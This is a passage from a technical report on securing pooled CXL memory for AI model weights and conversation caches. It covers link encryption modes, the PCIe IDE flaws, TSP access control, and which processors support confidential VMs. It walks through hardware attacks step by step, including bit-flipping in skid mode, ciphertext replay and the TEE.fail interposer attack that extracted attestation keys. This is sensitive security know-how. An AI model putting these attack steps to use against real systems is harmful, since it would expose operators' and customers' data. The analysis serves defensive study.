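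Makaram and Harriman also note that the test equipment engineers use to debug links can't interpret encrypted traffic without the keys. One solution is to agree on debugging keys in advance. If a production server accepted those keys, anyone who knew them could read its traffic.

CXL 3.0 added a stop message that lets the two ends of a link turn IDE off together. All later traffic crosses the link unprotected. *The Evolution of CXL.CacheMem IDE* (ShuWang, 2025), an article on the website of the chip-design company Cadence, describes the exchange but not how a receiver would reject a forged stop message. The specification's error codes refer to a setting that enables the exchange, so an operator that never needs it could presumably leave it disabled.

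### When a check fails

Ordinary transmission errors don't disturb IDE. The receiver first checks the link's error-checking code, and if that fails, the sender transmits the flit again. *Enhancing Security in CXL* (Arora, 2025) describes a test of this at Siemens EDA, which makes chip verification software. The test adds random transmission errors, and the receiver should still process every flit normally and keep the link secure.

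An interposer that alters a flit can recalculate the error-checking code to pass the error check, but the MAC will be wrong. The receiver then drops the flits, records an error, and discards all further IDE traffic until the link resets. The device must erase its secrets or block access to them. After the reset, the two ends need new keys.

A configuration mistake can look like an attack. In another of Arora's tests, the two ends of the link use different keys, and the expected result is an integrity failure in the same error register. An operator who sees this error would have to find out whether someone tampered with the cable or software installed the wrong key.

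An attacker with an interposer can also trigger this response by changing one bit, which cuts off the server. Makaram and Harriman exclude denial of service from IDE's aims, and such an attacker could also just break the connection. In a switched pool, a failure on the one link between the switch and the device could cut off every server at once. If the device responded by erasing all its memory, the operator would also lose the conversation caches of hosts whose own links were intact.

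### Two modes

The receiver can't verify a group of flits until its code arrives. In containment mode, it holds the commands and data until the check succeeds. In skid mode, it releases them as soon as it has decrypted them, then checks the code afterwards.

The older 68-byte flits run at up to 32 GT/s and the newer 256-byte flits at up to 64 GT/s, according to SNIA's *CXL Enabling an interoperable ecosystem* (2023). Makaram and Harriman give the group sizes for the older format, and ShuWang gives those for the newer one. A 68-byte flit carries at most 64 bytes of data. A 256-byte flit has 15 slots, of which at most 14 carry data, and each holds 16 bytes:

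14 × 16 = 224 bytes of data per flit

The code may arrive slightly after its group ends. The receiver reports an error if it hasn't come within six flits in the older format, or within two in the newer one. Adding those flits to the group gives an upper limit on how much unchecked data a receiver could use in skid mode:

68-byte flits: (128 + 6) × 64 = 8,576 bytes

256-byte flits: (32 + 2) × 224 = 7,616 bytes

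| Flit size | Mode | Flits in a group | Data used before the check | Share of slots taken by codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 bytes | Containment | 5 | None | 5% |
| 68 bytes | Skid | 128 | Up to 8,576 bytes | 0.2% |
| 256 bytes | Containment | 2 | None | 3.3% |
| 256 bytes | Skid | 32 | Up to 7,616 bytes | 0.2% |

A busy sixteen-lane link carries these amounts in about 140 nanoseconds in the older format and 70 in the newer one. But the limit is set in flits, not time, so an attacker who altered the start of a group and then blocked the link would delay the check until some other mechanism detected the broken connection.

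#### What an attacker could do in skid mode

Encryption alone doesn't prevent an attacker from changing specific bits. Because AES-GCM combines the data with a keystream bit by bit, flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit after decryption. An attacker who knew where a particular weight would appear could flip its top exponent bit without being able to read the weight. A full group of 68-byte flits can hold 4,096 weights in FP16 format.

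Such an attack would probably achieve little against a model as it loads, because the link would shut down almost immediately, the transfer would fail, and well-written software would discard the partial copy. Small pieces of control data, such as the index server's replies in Alibaba's *Beluga*, are more exposed because a processor can act on a single 64-byte line as soon as it arrives. Compiled code in a pool would also be a good target.

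Altered writes could outlast the attack. In skid mode, a device might store a changed value before it detects that the message's authentication code is wrong. The attacker could also flip a bit of the address, so that valid data overwrites the wrong memory line. Unless the device cleared or blocked the affected memory, a host with a separate link to the device could continue to read the corrupted data.

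Makaram and Harriman agree that skid mode carries an additional security risk, which designers have to weigh against the mode's speed. Both modes remain available in the newest products, including the CXL 4.0 encryption module from Synopsys, which sells ready-made designs to chip makers.

### What encryption costs

Makaram and Harriman describe skid mode as adding little or no latency. In containment mode, the first flit in a group waits longest. If the link is busy and the code arrives as late as the rules allow, that flit waits for 11 flits in the older format or four in the newer one. On a sixteen-lane link at full speed, this takes

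68-byte flits: 11 × 68 bytes ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 12 ns

256-byte flits: 4 × 256 bytes ÷ 128 GB/s = 8 ns

This delay can occur twice in a read, on the request and on the reply, though codes usually arrive sooner. On a quiet link, the sender might wait a long time for enough flits to fill a group, so it can end the group early and send a shortened sequence with its own code. It must then send some idle flits before starting the next group.

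The encryption hardware can add its own delay. Semiconductor Engineering's *Latency Considerations Of IDE Deployment On CXL Interconnects* says a standard AES-GCM engine running at 1 GHz adds 14 nanoseconds or more, which can raise latency by 40% or more. That percentage must refer to the link alone, since 14 nanoseconds is about 5% of the 269 nanoseconds Meta measured for a complete read from its expander. The article promotes a controller from the chip designer Rambus, which claims its design adds no latency. Neither the 14-nanosecond figure nor Rambus's claim comes from a test of a working CXL server.

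Containment mode sends one authentication code for every five flits. Each code takes one slot, and a 68-byte flit has four, so the codes use one slot in 20. Loading a stored 40 GiB conversation at 47 GB/s would therefore take 0.96 seconds instead of 0.91. Most AI operators would hardly notice the difference, so containment mode seems the better choice for model state unless an application makes many small, urgent reads.

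### Where the data become readable

IDE protects CXL.mem traffic on one link at a time. With a switch in between, the host and the memory device don't share a key. When a host writes part of a conversation cache to a pool:

1. The host encrypts the data with the key for its link to the switch.
2. The switch decrypts the data and reads the address to choose the outgoing port.
3. The switch encrypts the data again with the key for its link to the device.
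4. The device decrypts the data and writes them to its memory chips.

| Place | State of the data with IDE on |
|---|---|
| Link from host to switch | Encrypted |
| Inside the switch | Readable |
| Link from switch to device | Encrypted with a different key |
| Inside the device's controller | Readable |
| Memory chips | Readable, unless the host or device also encrypts stored data |

A switch with malicious firmware could copy or change the data, then send it on with a valid integrity code. Makaram and Harriman therefore include the switch in the trusted computing base, the components that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Each additional level of switches adds another place where the data can be read. An operator that checks only the memory device's identity and firmware leaves the switches unchecked. IDE also ends before the wiring to the memory chips, and *TEE Anchor*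 (2026) describes interposer attacks on that kind of wiring in ordinary servers.

CXL.io can keep data encrypted as it passes through a switch. Its IDE offers "selective" streams, which use one key for the whole path from the host's port to the device. The switch can read the packet headers, which it needs for routing, but not the data. Makaram and Harriman explain why CXL.mem originally lacked an equivalent, before a 2026 change to the standard concerning switch passthrough. In PCIe, each packet goes to one destination, so a switch can forward it whole. In CXL.mem, one integrity code covers a group of flits, which may be going to several devices. Once the switch separates them, no device has everything it needs to check the code. Putting a code in every flit would solve this, but in the older format it would take a quarter of the slots.

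A 2025 Linux patch, in Patchew's *PCI/IDE*, prepares the operating system to use PCIe's selective streams but not its link streams. An operator that enabled IDE this way would still have to set up CXL.mem's own scheme to protect pooled memory.

Devices that connect directly to several hosts avoid the switch, but each connection has its own IDE settings. If two servers share a model's weights and only one has an encrypted link, a probe on the other server's link could read the weights. Makaram and Harriman leave it to the device whether to allow this mix of encrypted and unencrypted links.

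### Three flaws in PCIe IDE

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, disclosed three flaws in the PCIe IDE specification that four Intel employees had found. The flaws involve valid packets that arrive in the wrong order or after circumstances have changed. None of them lets an attacker break the encryption itself.

CVE-2025-9612 allows an attacker to reorder encrypted packets without detection. For example, a network card might write a block of a conversation cache into a server's memory, then respond to a check on whether the write has finished. If an attacker delayed the write but let the response through, the server could read the old contents of that memory and treat them as the new block.

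**CVE-2025-9613** involves the tags that match replies to requests. If a reply takes too long, the requester gives up and may reuse the tag for a new request. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) explains that the old reply can then arrive and be mistaken for the reply to the new request. The requester may use stale data or data from a different security context.

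**CVE-2025-9614** can occur when an operator reassigns a device. Writes from the previous user may still be in transit, and unless the system properly changes the keys and clears those writes, the device may process them for the new user. For example, one customer's delayed data could end up in another customer's confidential virtual machine after a GPU is reassigned.

#### Who is affected, and how seriously

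*Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), from the security coordination centre CERT/CC, lists Intel and AMD as affected by all three flaws. It lists NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight as unaffected, and many other companies as unknown. Intel (2025) lists its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores and two related series for network equipment as affected. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) lists the EPYC 9005 processors and their embedded versions as possibly affected.

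AMD scores the severity of each flaw at 1.8 out of 10, which counts as low. Intel also rates them low, at 3.0 on an older version of the scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists a medium score of 6.5 on the same older scale, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) lists 5.1.

The low scores partly reflect how much access an attacker needs. CERT/CC describes an attacker with physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface, and Intel describes one who already controls privileged software. On most servers, such an attacker has easier options. But operators use IDE largely to protect data from people with that access, so the scores understate the problem for confidential computing. According to The Hacker News (2025), PCI-SIG warned that an attacker could "breach isolation between trusted execution environments".

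#### The corrections

CERT/CC advises manufacturers to apply Erratum #1 for PCIe 6.0, and operators to install the resulting firmware updates. PCI-SIG has also drafted a change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" (a TLP is a PCIe packet) for inclusion in PCIe 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply this change to PCIe 5 systems.

Intel published separate guidance for each flaw. For CVE-2025-9614, it also recommends the first production release of TDX Connect, which extends Intel's confidential virtual machines to devices. CERT/CC warns that operating systems and applications may not detect these problems directly, so a server with no errors in its logs may still be unsafe.

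### Which CXL traffic the flaws reach

CERT/CC, AMD and Intel don't mention CXL in their notices, so the answer has to come from how each protocol uses IDE.

| Traffic | Protection | Do the flaws apply? |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe devices, including many GPUs | PCIe IDE | Yes, on affected systems |
| CXL.io | PCIe IDE | Probably |
| CXL.cache and CXL.mem | CXL's own IDE scheme | Not established |

PCI-SIG traces the flaws to the engineering change that introduced PCIe IDE, and Makaram and Harriman say that IDE on CXL.io is based on the same change. CXL.io therefore probably has the same flaws wherever a manufacturer hasn't applied the corrections. The flaws would affect configuration and direct memory access, but not the ordinary reads and writes that a processor sends to pooled memory.

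The reordering flaw looks unlikely to carry over to CXL.mem, because the integrity code covers a whole group of flits in order and the counter fixes the order of the groups. The other two flaws are harder to rule out. A late reply or an old write can be valid when the sender encrypts it, so a correct integrity code doesn't show whether the receiver should still accept it. Whether that can happen depends on how hosts and devices reuse tags and clear pending traffic.

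A flaw in CXL.io could still affect CXL.mem indirectly, because device settings travel over CXL.io. Makaram and Harriman expect changes to those settings to affect the CXL.mem connection in many cases, so an operator that uses CXL only for memory still has reason to install the PCIe corrections. The keys for CXL.mem also travel over CXL.io, but an SPDM session encrypts them separately, so reordering packets shouldn't reveal them.

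## Can a confidential virtual machine safely use CXL memory?

IDE protects data moving between a host and a memory device, but it doesn't control which software on the host can read that data. A confidential virtual machine needs this control because its owner doesn't trust the hypervisor, the operator's software that runs virtual machines and gives them memory. CXL 3.1 introduced TSP for this purpose. TSP covers memory attached directly to a host, including pools where each host has its own part, but not memory that several hosts share. AMD says its processors protect CXL memory, while Intel's first processors for confidential virtual machines could not protect it.

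### Why local protection stops at the CXL port

A processor protects local memory with circuits in its own memory controllers. Intel (2026) describes how this works in TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts memory with different keys and uses the top bits of each physical address to select a key. It reserves some keys for confidential virtual machines, and the hypervisor can't use those keys.

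Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hypervisor from copying or overwriting the encrypted data, so the processor also keeps an ownership bit for every 64-byte line. The bit becomes 1 when a confidential virtual machine writes the line and 0 when other software does. A hypervisor that reads a line marked 1 gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. If a confidential virtual machine reads a line marked 0, the processor returns the same pattern and reports an error, since other software has probably overwritten the line.

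The processor stores the ownership bit in the memory's error-correction data or in a separate table. But a CXL device has its own controller, which manages the memory chips and their error-correction data. An ordinary CXL read returns 64 bytes with no ownership bit for the processor to check. The firmware checks for aliases at start-up and locks the memory configuration, but neither the check nor the lock covers a CXL device that the operator adds later.

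AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, has a similar gap in a pool. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller and a Reverse Map Table that protects memory from a hypervisor that controls the page tables. The table records which virtual machine owns each page, but it can't stop a second server's requests, which don't pass through it. If the device accepted them, that server could overwrite the first server's encrypted pages or put old versions back. (This is an inference from the route the requests take, not an experimental result.)

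Local memory isn't fully protected either. Intel says TDX does not prevent someone with physical access from replaying old data, even in its stronger mode, which adds an integrity code to every line of memory.

### Setting up a device with TSP

TSP has the memory device do part of the processor's job by storing a marker for protected memory, checking requests against it and reporting the result. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.1*, by Das Sharma and Wagh, describes the aim as bringing directly attached memory devices inside a confidential virtual machine's trust boundary. The device therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base.

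The setup has five steps:

1. **Check capabilities.** The host reads a bit that shows whether the device supports TSP, then asks which kinds of access control it offers.
2. **Authenticate the device.** The host uses SPDM 1.2 or later to check the device's identity and firmware measurements.
3. **Secure the link.** The host and device agree on keys and turn on IDE.
4. **Set and lock the configuration.** The host programs the device's address decoders and then locks the device, so that the hypervisor can't later redirect the virtual machine's addresses.
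5. **Mark the memory.** The host tells the device which memory belongs to confidential virtual machines. The device records this as the "TE state", which is 1 for protected memory and 0 for everything else.

Devices can differ considerably in the protection they offer. The table shows the options in the CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024), a notice that changed version 3.1 of the CXL specification.

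| Optional capability | What the device does |
|---|---|
| Read access control | Returns all ones when a read doesn't match the memory's state |
| Write access control | Drops a write that doesn't match |
| Implicit state change | Changes a line's state to match each write |
| Explicit change over the link | Changes the state when it receives a special memory command |
| Explicit change through SPDM | Changes the state when it receives a message in the secure session |
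| Clearing on a state change | Overwrites the affected memory with zeros before completing an explicit change |

Some of these capabilities depend on others. For example, a device with write access control must also support explicit state changes. But a device can support TSP without either kind of access control, so an operator needs to check each capability separately.

Suppose a confidential virtual machine releases 256 MiB of conversation caches and the host changes the memory's state from 1 to 0. If the device doesn't clear the memory, ordinary software can then read whatever is left there. To prevent this, trusted software would have to erase the data first, or the host would have to rely on encryption to keep it unreadable.

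The markers take up 0.2% of the memory. A 256 GiB device has 2^32 lines of 64 bytes, so one bit per line comes to 512 MiB.

### A matching read and a mismatched one

Each read carries an "intent" that shows whether it comes from a confidential virtual machine. Suppose such a machine has stored model weights in a line with a TE state of 1 and now needs them again:

1. The processor doesn't find the line in its caches, so it sends the device a MemRdTEE request, which has an intent of 1.
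2. The device looks up the line and finds a state of 1.
3. The device returns the weights in a MemDataTEE reply. The reply also shows a state of 1, so the processor gives the data to the virtual machine.

Now suppose the hypervisor tries to read the same line:

1. The processor sends an ordinary MemRd request, which has an intent of 0.
2. The device finds a state of 1, so the request doesn't match.
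3. The device again sends a MemDataTEE reply, which tells the processor that the line is protected. If the device has read access control, the reply contains 512 ones instead of the weights.

A device without read access control would presumably return the real contents, so the processor would have to withhold them from the hypervisor. That is safe only if the processor checks the state in every reply.

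| Request | Line's state | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRdTEE | 1 | MemDataTEE | A confidential virtual machine reads protected data |
| MemRd | 0 | MemData | Ordinary software reads ordinary data |
| MemRd | 1 | MemDataTEE | Mismatch: ordinary software tried to read protected data |
| MemRdTEE | 0 | MemData | Mismatch: a confidential virtual machine expected protected data |

The last mismatch can reveal tampering. If the device uses implicit state changes, a hypervisor that overwrites a line of weights also changes the line's state to 0. The virtual machine loses the weights, but its processor can detect the overwrite on the next read instead of loading false values. With write access control, the device would drop the hypervisor's write and the weights would stay intact.

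The TE state is only one bit, so it doesn't distinguish one confidential virtual machine from another. If two customers' machines on the same host both keep conversations in a CXL device, all of that memory has a state of 1. The processor has to keep the two customers' data separate using its own tables and encryption keys.

TSP also relies on the device following the protocol. A malicious device could ignore the state or return old data with the right marker. A card like Boje's, which ignores an address bit, could still pass both authentication and locking.

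### When the device tracks cached copies

The original version of TSP covered HDM-H, memory for which the host tracks cached copies. The 2024 notice added HDM-DB, for which the device tracks the copies and recalls them using back-invalidation. This matters for accelerators that compute on data in their own memory, because the host and the accelerator may both use the same cache line.

A mismatched request could corrupt the device's records. For example, a confidential virtual machine's processor may hold an exclusive, modified copy of a line when the hypervisor sends an ordinary read for the same line. A device that followed the usual rules might then record the processor's copy as shared, even though the processor still holds the only current version. Another reader could then get stale data. The notice therefore forbids a device from downgrading its record because of a mismatched read.

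Some devices need the host's help to keep their records correct after a mismatch. They report this during setup, and the host must then flush caches or avoid caching the mismatched line. An operator should check whether its processor and system software do this, because the hardware on one side of the link doesn't solve the problem alone.

Changing the state also takes extra work because the device must first recall every cached copy of the affected memory. Until it finishes, it must block access or treat requests as mismatches. The cache for a 40 GiB conversation has about 671 million lines, so moving it in or out of protected memory could take noticeable time if many of those lines were still in processor caches. A single command can change a larger region, so each line doesn't need its own command.

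### What TSP covers

| Arrangement | Does TSP cover it? |
|---|---|
| A memory device attached directly to one host | Yes |
| A multi-headed device attached directly to several hosts, each with its own part | Yes |
| Dynamic capacity on a directly attached device | Yes |
| An accelerator attached directly to a memory device | Yes, since the 2024 notice |
| One CXL device behind a switch that forwards encrypted flits | Yes, since a 2026 notice |
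| Other devices behind switches, including multi-logical devices and global fabric-attached memory | No |
| Direct access between devices over CXL.mem or Unordered I/O | No |
| Several hosts using the same memory at the same time | No |
| Links that use the older 68-byte flits | No |

The entries for accelerators concern different connections, so they don't contradict each other. Das Sharma and Wagh explain that CXL 3.1 sends direct CXL.mem traffic between devices through fabric switches. The 2024 notice allows an accelerator with its own connection to a memory device to use TSP, but it doesn't cover the route through switches.

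The distinction between pooling and sharing matters more to AI operators. The 2024 notice covers pooling but excludes simultaneous sharing, and the 2026 notice adds only an exception for switches.

Four hosts with a pooled device could each keep a protected copy of a 140 GB model, but they would need 560 GB in total. Sharing one copy would save 420 GB, which is much of the reason to put weights in a pool, but TSP doesn't protect a shared copy.

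Processors can be equally restrictive inside one server. *CAEC* (2025), which proposes shared memory for confidential virtual machines on Arm processors, explains that SEV-SNP allows only one owner for each private page. Two confidential virtual machines on an AMD server therefore can't both map one private copy of a model's weights unless AMD changes the hardware. *CAEC* finds no such hardware barrier in TDX, but Intel's software currently checks that no other confidential virtual machine is using a page before mapping it.

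The 2024 notice also assumes that the host and device are directly connected, so it doesn't consider attacks by anything between them. It suggests that the host may need to encrypt memory on a larger fabric, and leaves this to a future version of TSP.

### Switches that can't decrypt the traffic

A normal CXL switch decrypts each flit to route it. TSP can't allow this because many confidential computing systems exclude switches from the trusted computing base. The CXL Consortium's *Link IDE Switch Passthrough* (2026) offers a limited workaround for version 4.0.

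The switch connects one port facing the host directly to one port facing the device. Every CXL.cache or CXL.mem flit that arrives at one port leaves through the other, so the switch doesn't need to read an address. The host and device set up IDE as if a single cable joined them, and the switch never has their keys. The switch replaces only the flit header and error-checking data, which IDE leaves unencrypted. CXL.io traffic still passes through the switch normally.

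The setup software first checks that the whole path supports this mode. It then configures the two switch ports and resets the links. After that, the host and device exchange information about their buffers directly. The switch needs new hardware, but the Consortium expects existing host and device ports to work.

The longer path adds delay, so a host or device may need larger buffers to keep the link busy. Congestion in CXL.mem can also delay CXL.io, unless both ends support an optional mechanism that signals when to stop sending flits.

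The mode has strict limits. The tree of devices visible to the host through the switch can contain PCIe devices but only one CXL device. The link must use 256-byte flits. The mode doesn't work with multi-logical devices or with port-based routing, which large CXL fabrics use.

| AI design | Does passthrough help? |
|---|---|
| One server with a CXL accelerator behind a switch, beside PCIe network cards | Yes |
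| One server with a single memory expander behind a switch | Yes |
| Several servers dividing one multi-logical device | No |
| Alibaba's *Beluga*, where up to 16 servers can map the whole pool | No |
| The Engram table that Ma and colleagues put on one card for several servers | No |

Neither passthrough nor TSP covers the Engram design. It comes close because it uses only one memory card, but several servers read that card at the same time. Passthrough mainly suits accelerator servers. The Consortium says it is especially useful for CXL accelerators, and the engineer who sponsored the change works at NVIDIA.

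Multi-headed devices are therefore a clearer option for an operator that wants a protected pool, because they need no switch and TSP covers pooling among their hosts. The number of ports on the device limits how many hosts can share the pool.

### Which processors accept CXL memory

A specification helps only if the processor lets confidential virtual machines use CXL memory as private memory, which has full protection against the hypervisor.

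| Technology | Does it accept CXL memory as private memory? |
|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes on EPYC 9004 processors, according to AMD |
| Intel TDX, first generation | No |
| Intel TDX, later generations | Not established |
| Arm CCA | Not established |

#### AMD

In a 2023 white paper on its EPYC 9004 processors, AMD says SEV-SNP gives CXL memory the same security capabilities as local DDR5, regardless of the device's manufacturer or design. A later AMD product brief lists CXL memory encryption as a feature introduced with the EPYC 8004 and 9004 generation. Server makers and cloud companies have to enable these features, so a cloud that uses these processors may not offer them.

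AMD's protection relies on the processor, so it can keep data confidential without a marker in the memory device. It doesn't use TSP. According to AMD (2025), even the newer EPYC 9005 supports CXL 2.0, which predates TSP.

AMD's documents report no tests of attacks on CXL memory. The similarity to local DDR5 is also only partly reassuring, because the BadRAM attack on SEV-SNP worked through local memory.

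Owners of virtual machines may be able to avoid the risk. SEV-SNP lets an owner set a policy for where a virtual machine may run, which includes a setting called CXL_ALLOW. A Linux patch by Lendacky (2025, *KVM*) added this setting to those the hypervisor recognises. An owner with doubts about CXL could presumably refuse permission, but would then have fewer servers to choose from.

#### Intel

TDX accepts only memory that can provide its security guarantees, and the firmware lists the suitable ranges during start-up. According to Kai Huang's Linux kernel change *x86/virt/tdx*, CXL memory doesn't qualify on the first generation of TDX machines. TDX fails to start if an operator has already added CXL memory to Linux's ordinary memory.

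Adding CXL memory afterwards doesn't work either. The Linux kernel documentation page *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that Linux fixes the list of usable memory when TDX starts and blocks other memory from being brought into use. Nothing on the server, including ordinary virtual machines, can use the blocked CXL memory as normal system memory, because Linux requires every page it allocates to be suitable for TDX.

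Programs could still reach the memory through a device file. Ying Huang described this option in *x86, tdx, memory hotplug* in October 2024, while proposing a clearer error message for operators. A confidential virtual machine could use such memory as untrusted storage if it encrypted the data itself. In the same discussion, Dan Williams, another kernel developer, withdrew his approval of the patch after realising that Linux didn't check whether the memory present at start-up was suitable.

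Even if a later processor accepts CXL memory, pooled memory poses another problem. TDX is designed on the assumption that protected memory stays in the machine while the machine is running, but a fabric manager can take pooled memory back at any time. TSP covers dynamic capacity devices, but Linux would also have to change how it manages TDX memory before confidential virtual machines could benefit from this.

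According to Thomas_W_Intel in *Digging into Intel Flat Memory Mode for CXL memory*, the newer Xeon 6 processors support CXL memory expansion, and the added memory normally appears to the operating system as a separate group of memory without processor cores. These processors also support TDX, but that doesn't show that TDX works with CXL memory. In its April 2026 paper on memory protection, Intel doesn't mention CXL and warns that some chips don't support every protection for every type of memory.

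#### Memory devices

It is also unclear which memory devices on sale implement TSP. A device can follow CXL 3.1 or later without supporting TSP, because TSP is optional. A device that does support it has to report that support.

Manufacturers have ways to test their designs. The CXL Consortium's *Compliance chapter additions for TSP* (2024) added basic tests for directly attached HDM-H memory. Arora described tests at Siemens EDA that change a device's TE state and check its read access control. These tests can find design errors before production, but they don't show that an operator can buy a processor, memory device and software that work together.

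### How a protected GPU would reach the memory

A confidential virtual machine needs the processor's access to CXL memory to be protected. Because large models run on GPUs, it also needs a GPU that protects data while computing on it, and a secure connection to that GPU.

Intel says its TDX Connect protects the path between the processor and the GPU, while the processor protects its own memory and the GPU protects the data it holds. In 2025, Intel said that Xeon 6 supported TDX Connect and that NVIDIA planned to support the underlying method on its Blackwell GPUs, but that operating systems and devices weren't fully ready. AMD introduced its version, Trusted I/O, with EPYC 9005.

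If a processor supported both this connection and TSP, a GPU could load weights from CXL memory in four steps:

1. The GPU sends a read request to the host over its encrypted PCIe link.
2. The host checks that the GPU belongs to the confidential virtual machine and may use that address.
3. The host reads the CXL memory with an intent of 1, and the device returns the weights with a matching state.
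4. The host sends the weights to the GPU over the encrypted PCIe link.

This route is inferred from how the two protections work. AMD's product brief lists CXL memory and trusted GPUs separately and doesn't describe a GPU reading protected CXL memory. An operator would need to test the whole route, because a failure in the second step could let one customer's GPU read another customer's weights.

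TSP excludes direct access between devices over CXL.mem or Unordered I/O, which would let the GPU reach the memory device without going through the host. Switch passthrough doesn't remove this restriction. It lets a CXL device exchange CXL.io traffic with PCIe devices behind the same switch, but the device's CXL.mem traffic goes only to the host.

A GPU that is a CXL device could use passthrough to communicate securely with its host, but AMD supports accelerators with their own CXL memory on EPYC 9005 only as a proof of concept.

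Without a trusted connection to the GPU, the virtual machine has to use a buffer outside its protected memory. Linux already does this for most transfers between TDX virtual machines and devices. The hypervisor can read and change everything in that buffer, so the virtual machine must encrypt the weights or conversation before copying them there, and the GPU must decrypt and check the data on arrival. A 40 GiB conversation already takes 0.9 seconds to cross the CXL link, and this extra work adds another pass over all the data.

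## Can encryption protect data while it sits in the pool?

TSP can't protect data from the memory device, because the device enforces TSP's rules. Encryption can, if the host encrypts the data before sending it and keeps the key to itself. But the memory encryption in today's servers mainly provides secrecy and doesn't stop replay, in which an attacker puts back old data that was once valid. Researchers have designed schemes that would detect replay across terabytes of memory, but have tested them only in simulation.

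### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

*Toleo* (Dong, Rosenblum and Narayanasamy, 2024) distinguishes three guarantees. Confidentiality means an attacker can't read the data. Integrity means the processor detects any change an attacker makes. Freshness means a read returns the latest value written to that address, so an attacker can't replay an old value.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS. In simplified form, it calculates

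ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose one location in a pool records which model version the servers should load. The table uses made-up, shortened ciphertexts.

| Day | Value the operator writes | Ciphertext in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Version 4 | 9C |
| Tuesday | Version 5 | 27 |
| Wednesday | Version 4 again, because version 5 was faulty | 9C |

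Someone who sees only the ciphertexts learns that the operator went back to Monday's value. If they can also write to the pool, they can put 27 back on Thursday. The servers will decrypt it correctly and load the faulty model, although the attacker never had the key.

An attacker who changes AES-XTS ciphertext can damage the weights but can't choose their new values. AES works on 16 bytes at a time, so changing one bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block, or eight FP16 weights. Without an integrity check, the processor accepts the scrambled values.

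### What TEE.fail learned from repeated ciphertext

*TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) on an attack disclosed in October 2025, showed how much repeated ciphertext can reveal. They built an interposer for DDR5 memory for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system:

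1. The attacker places the interposer between the processor and one memory module. Intel requires at least eight modules for TDX, so the attacker changes the operating system to put the target's data on the module under observation.
2. The target program prepares to sign a message with its secret key. It first fills a table with intermediate results, and the attacker records their ciphertexts.
3. The program works through the secret key a few bits at a time, using those bits to select an entry from the table.
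4. The attacker matches the ciphertext of each selected entry to the recorded ones, which reveals the bits.

The attacker also flushes the processor's caches so that these accesses reach the memory module.

The team extracted an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could forge proof that any program was running inside a TDX virtual machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential GPUs by presenting proof from a different computer, while running the GPU work without protection.

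AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it didn't stop the interposer, which reads the wires directly. The team extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on these processors too.

AMD plans no fix, as with Battering RAM, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) also considers such physical attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing processors. Intel separately tells customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

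#### What this means for a pool

The experiment used memory attached directly to the processor, not CXL memory. But a CXL expander often has ordinary memory modules behind its controller, so if the host encrypts data with AES-XTS, the ciphertext should repeat on those modules' wires in the same way.

With a pool, an attacker might not need an interposer to read ciphertext. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD relies on the processor's memory controller to hide ciphertext, and that a second host's requests to the pool would bypass that controller. Nobody has demonstrated this attack on CXL.

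Forged attestation may be a greater danger to model owners. Suppose an owner stores encrypted weights in a pool and sends the decryption key to any machine that proves it is running a confidential virtual machine. Someone with an extracted attestation key could forge that proof and receive the decryption key.

Other researchers have used ciphertext leaks to attack machine learning directly. In *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, Peng, Li and Zhang (2025) exploited repetition in hardware memory encryption to reconstruct training data. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in ciphertext.

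Weights that stay unchanged in a pool reveal little through repetition, because each address receives only one value. Conversation caches reveal more. If two conversations start with the same text and a server writes their identical cache entries to the same addresses at different times, an observer can see that the entries match.

### Host encryption and device encryption

With host encryption, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the device, which never has the key. This works only if requests to CXL memory pass through the processor's encryption engine. A patent document, *Cryptographic protection of memory attached over interconnects*, points out that they may not, so operators need to check this path for each processor.

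Device encryption puts the engine in the CXL controller. Intel's *Memory encryption engine interface in compute express link (CXL) attached memory controllers*, another patent document, describes how this could serve confidential virtual machines:

1. Trusted software on the host checks the device's identity and firmware with SPDM.
2. It assigns the virtual machine a key number and asks the device to create a random key for it.
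3. The processor puts the key number in the upper bits of each address. A host with 512 keys would use nine bits.
4. The device selects the matching key, then encrypts the data before storing it or decrypts it before returning it.

Because the device has the keys, a malicious device can read everything.

| | Host encrypts | Device encrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Where the key is | In the host's processor | In the device's controller |
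| Can a malicious device read the data? | No | Yes |
| Can an ordinary switch read the data? | No | Yes, even with IDE on |
| Does a stolen memory module reveal the data? | No | No, unless the thief also gets the key |
| What can another host read if it gains access by mistake? | Ciphertext | Possibly the data, depending on how the device chooses keys |

Marvell offers 256-bit AES-XTS in its Structera A, a CXL device with its own processor cores for AI inference and similar work. Device encryption suits this work because the cores couldn't compute on data that only the host could decrypt. Device encryption also protects old conversations on a drive that someone removes from a rack, but it wouldn't protect them from malicious firmware in the controller.

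#### When several hosts share the weights

Device encryption makes sharing easy because the device stores one encrypted copy and decrypts it for each host that has permission. Secrecy then depends on the same access controls as before, plus encryption on every link.

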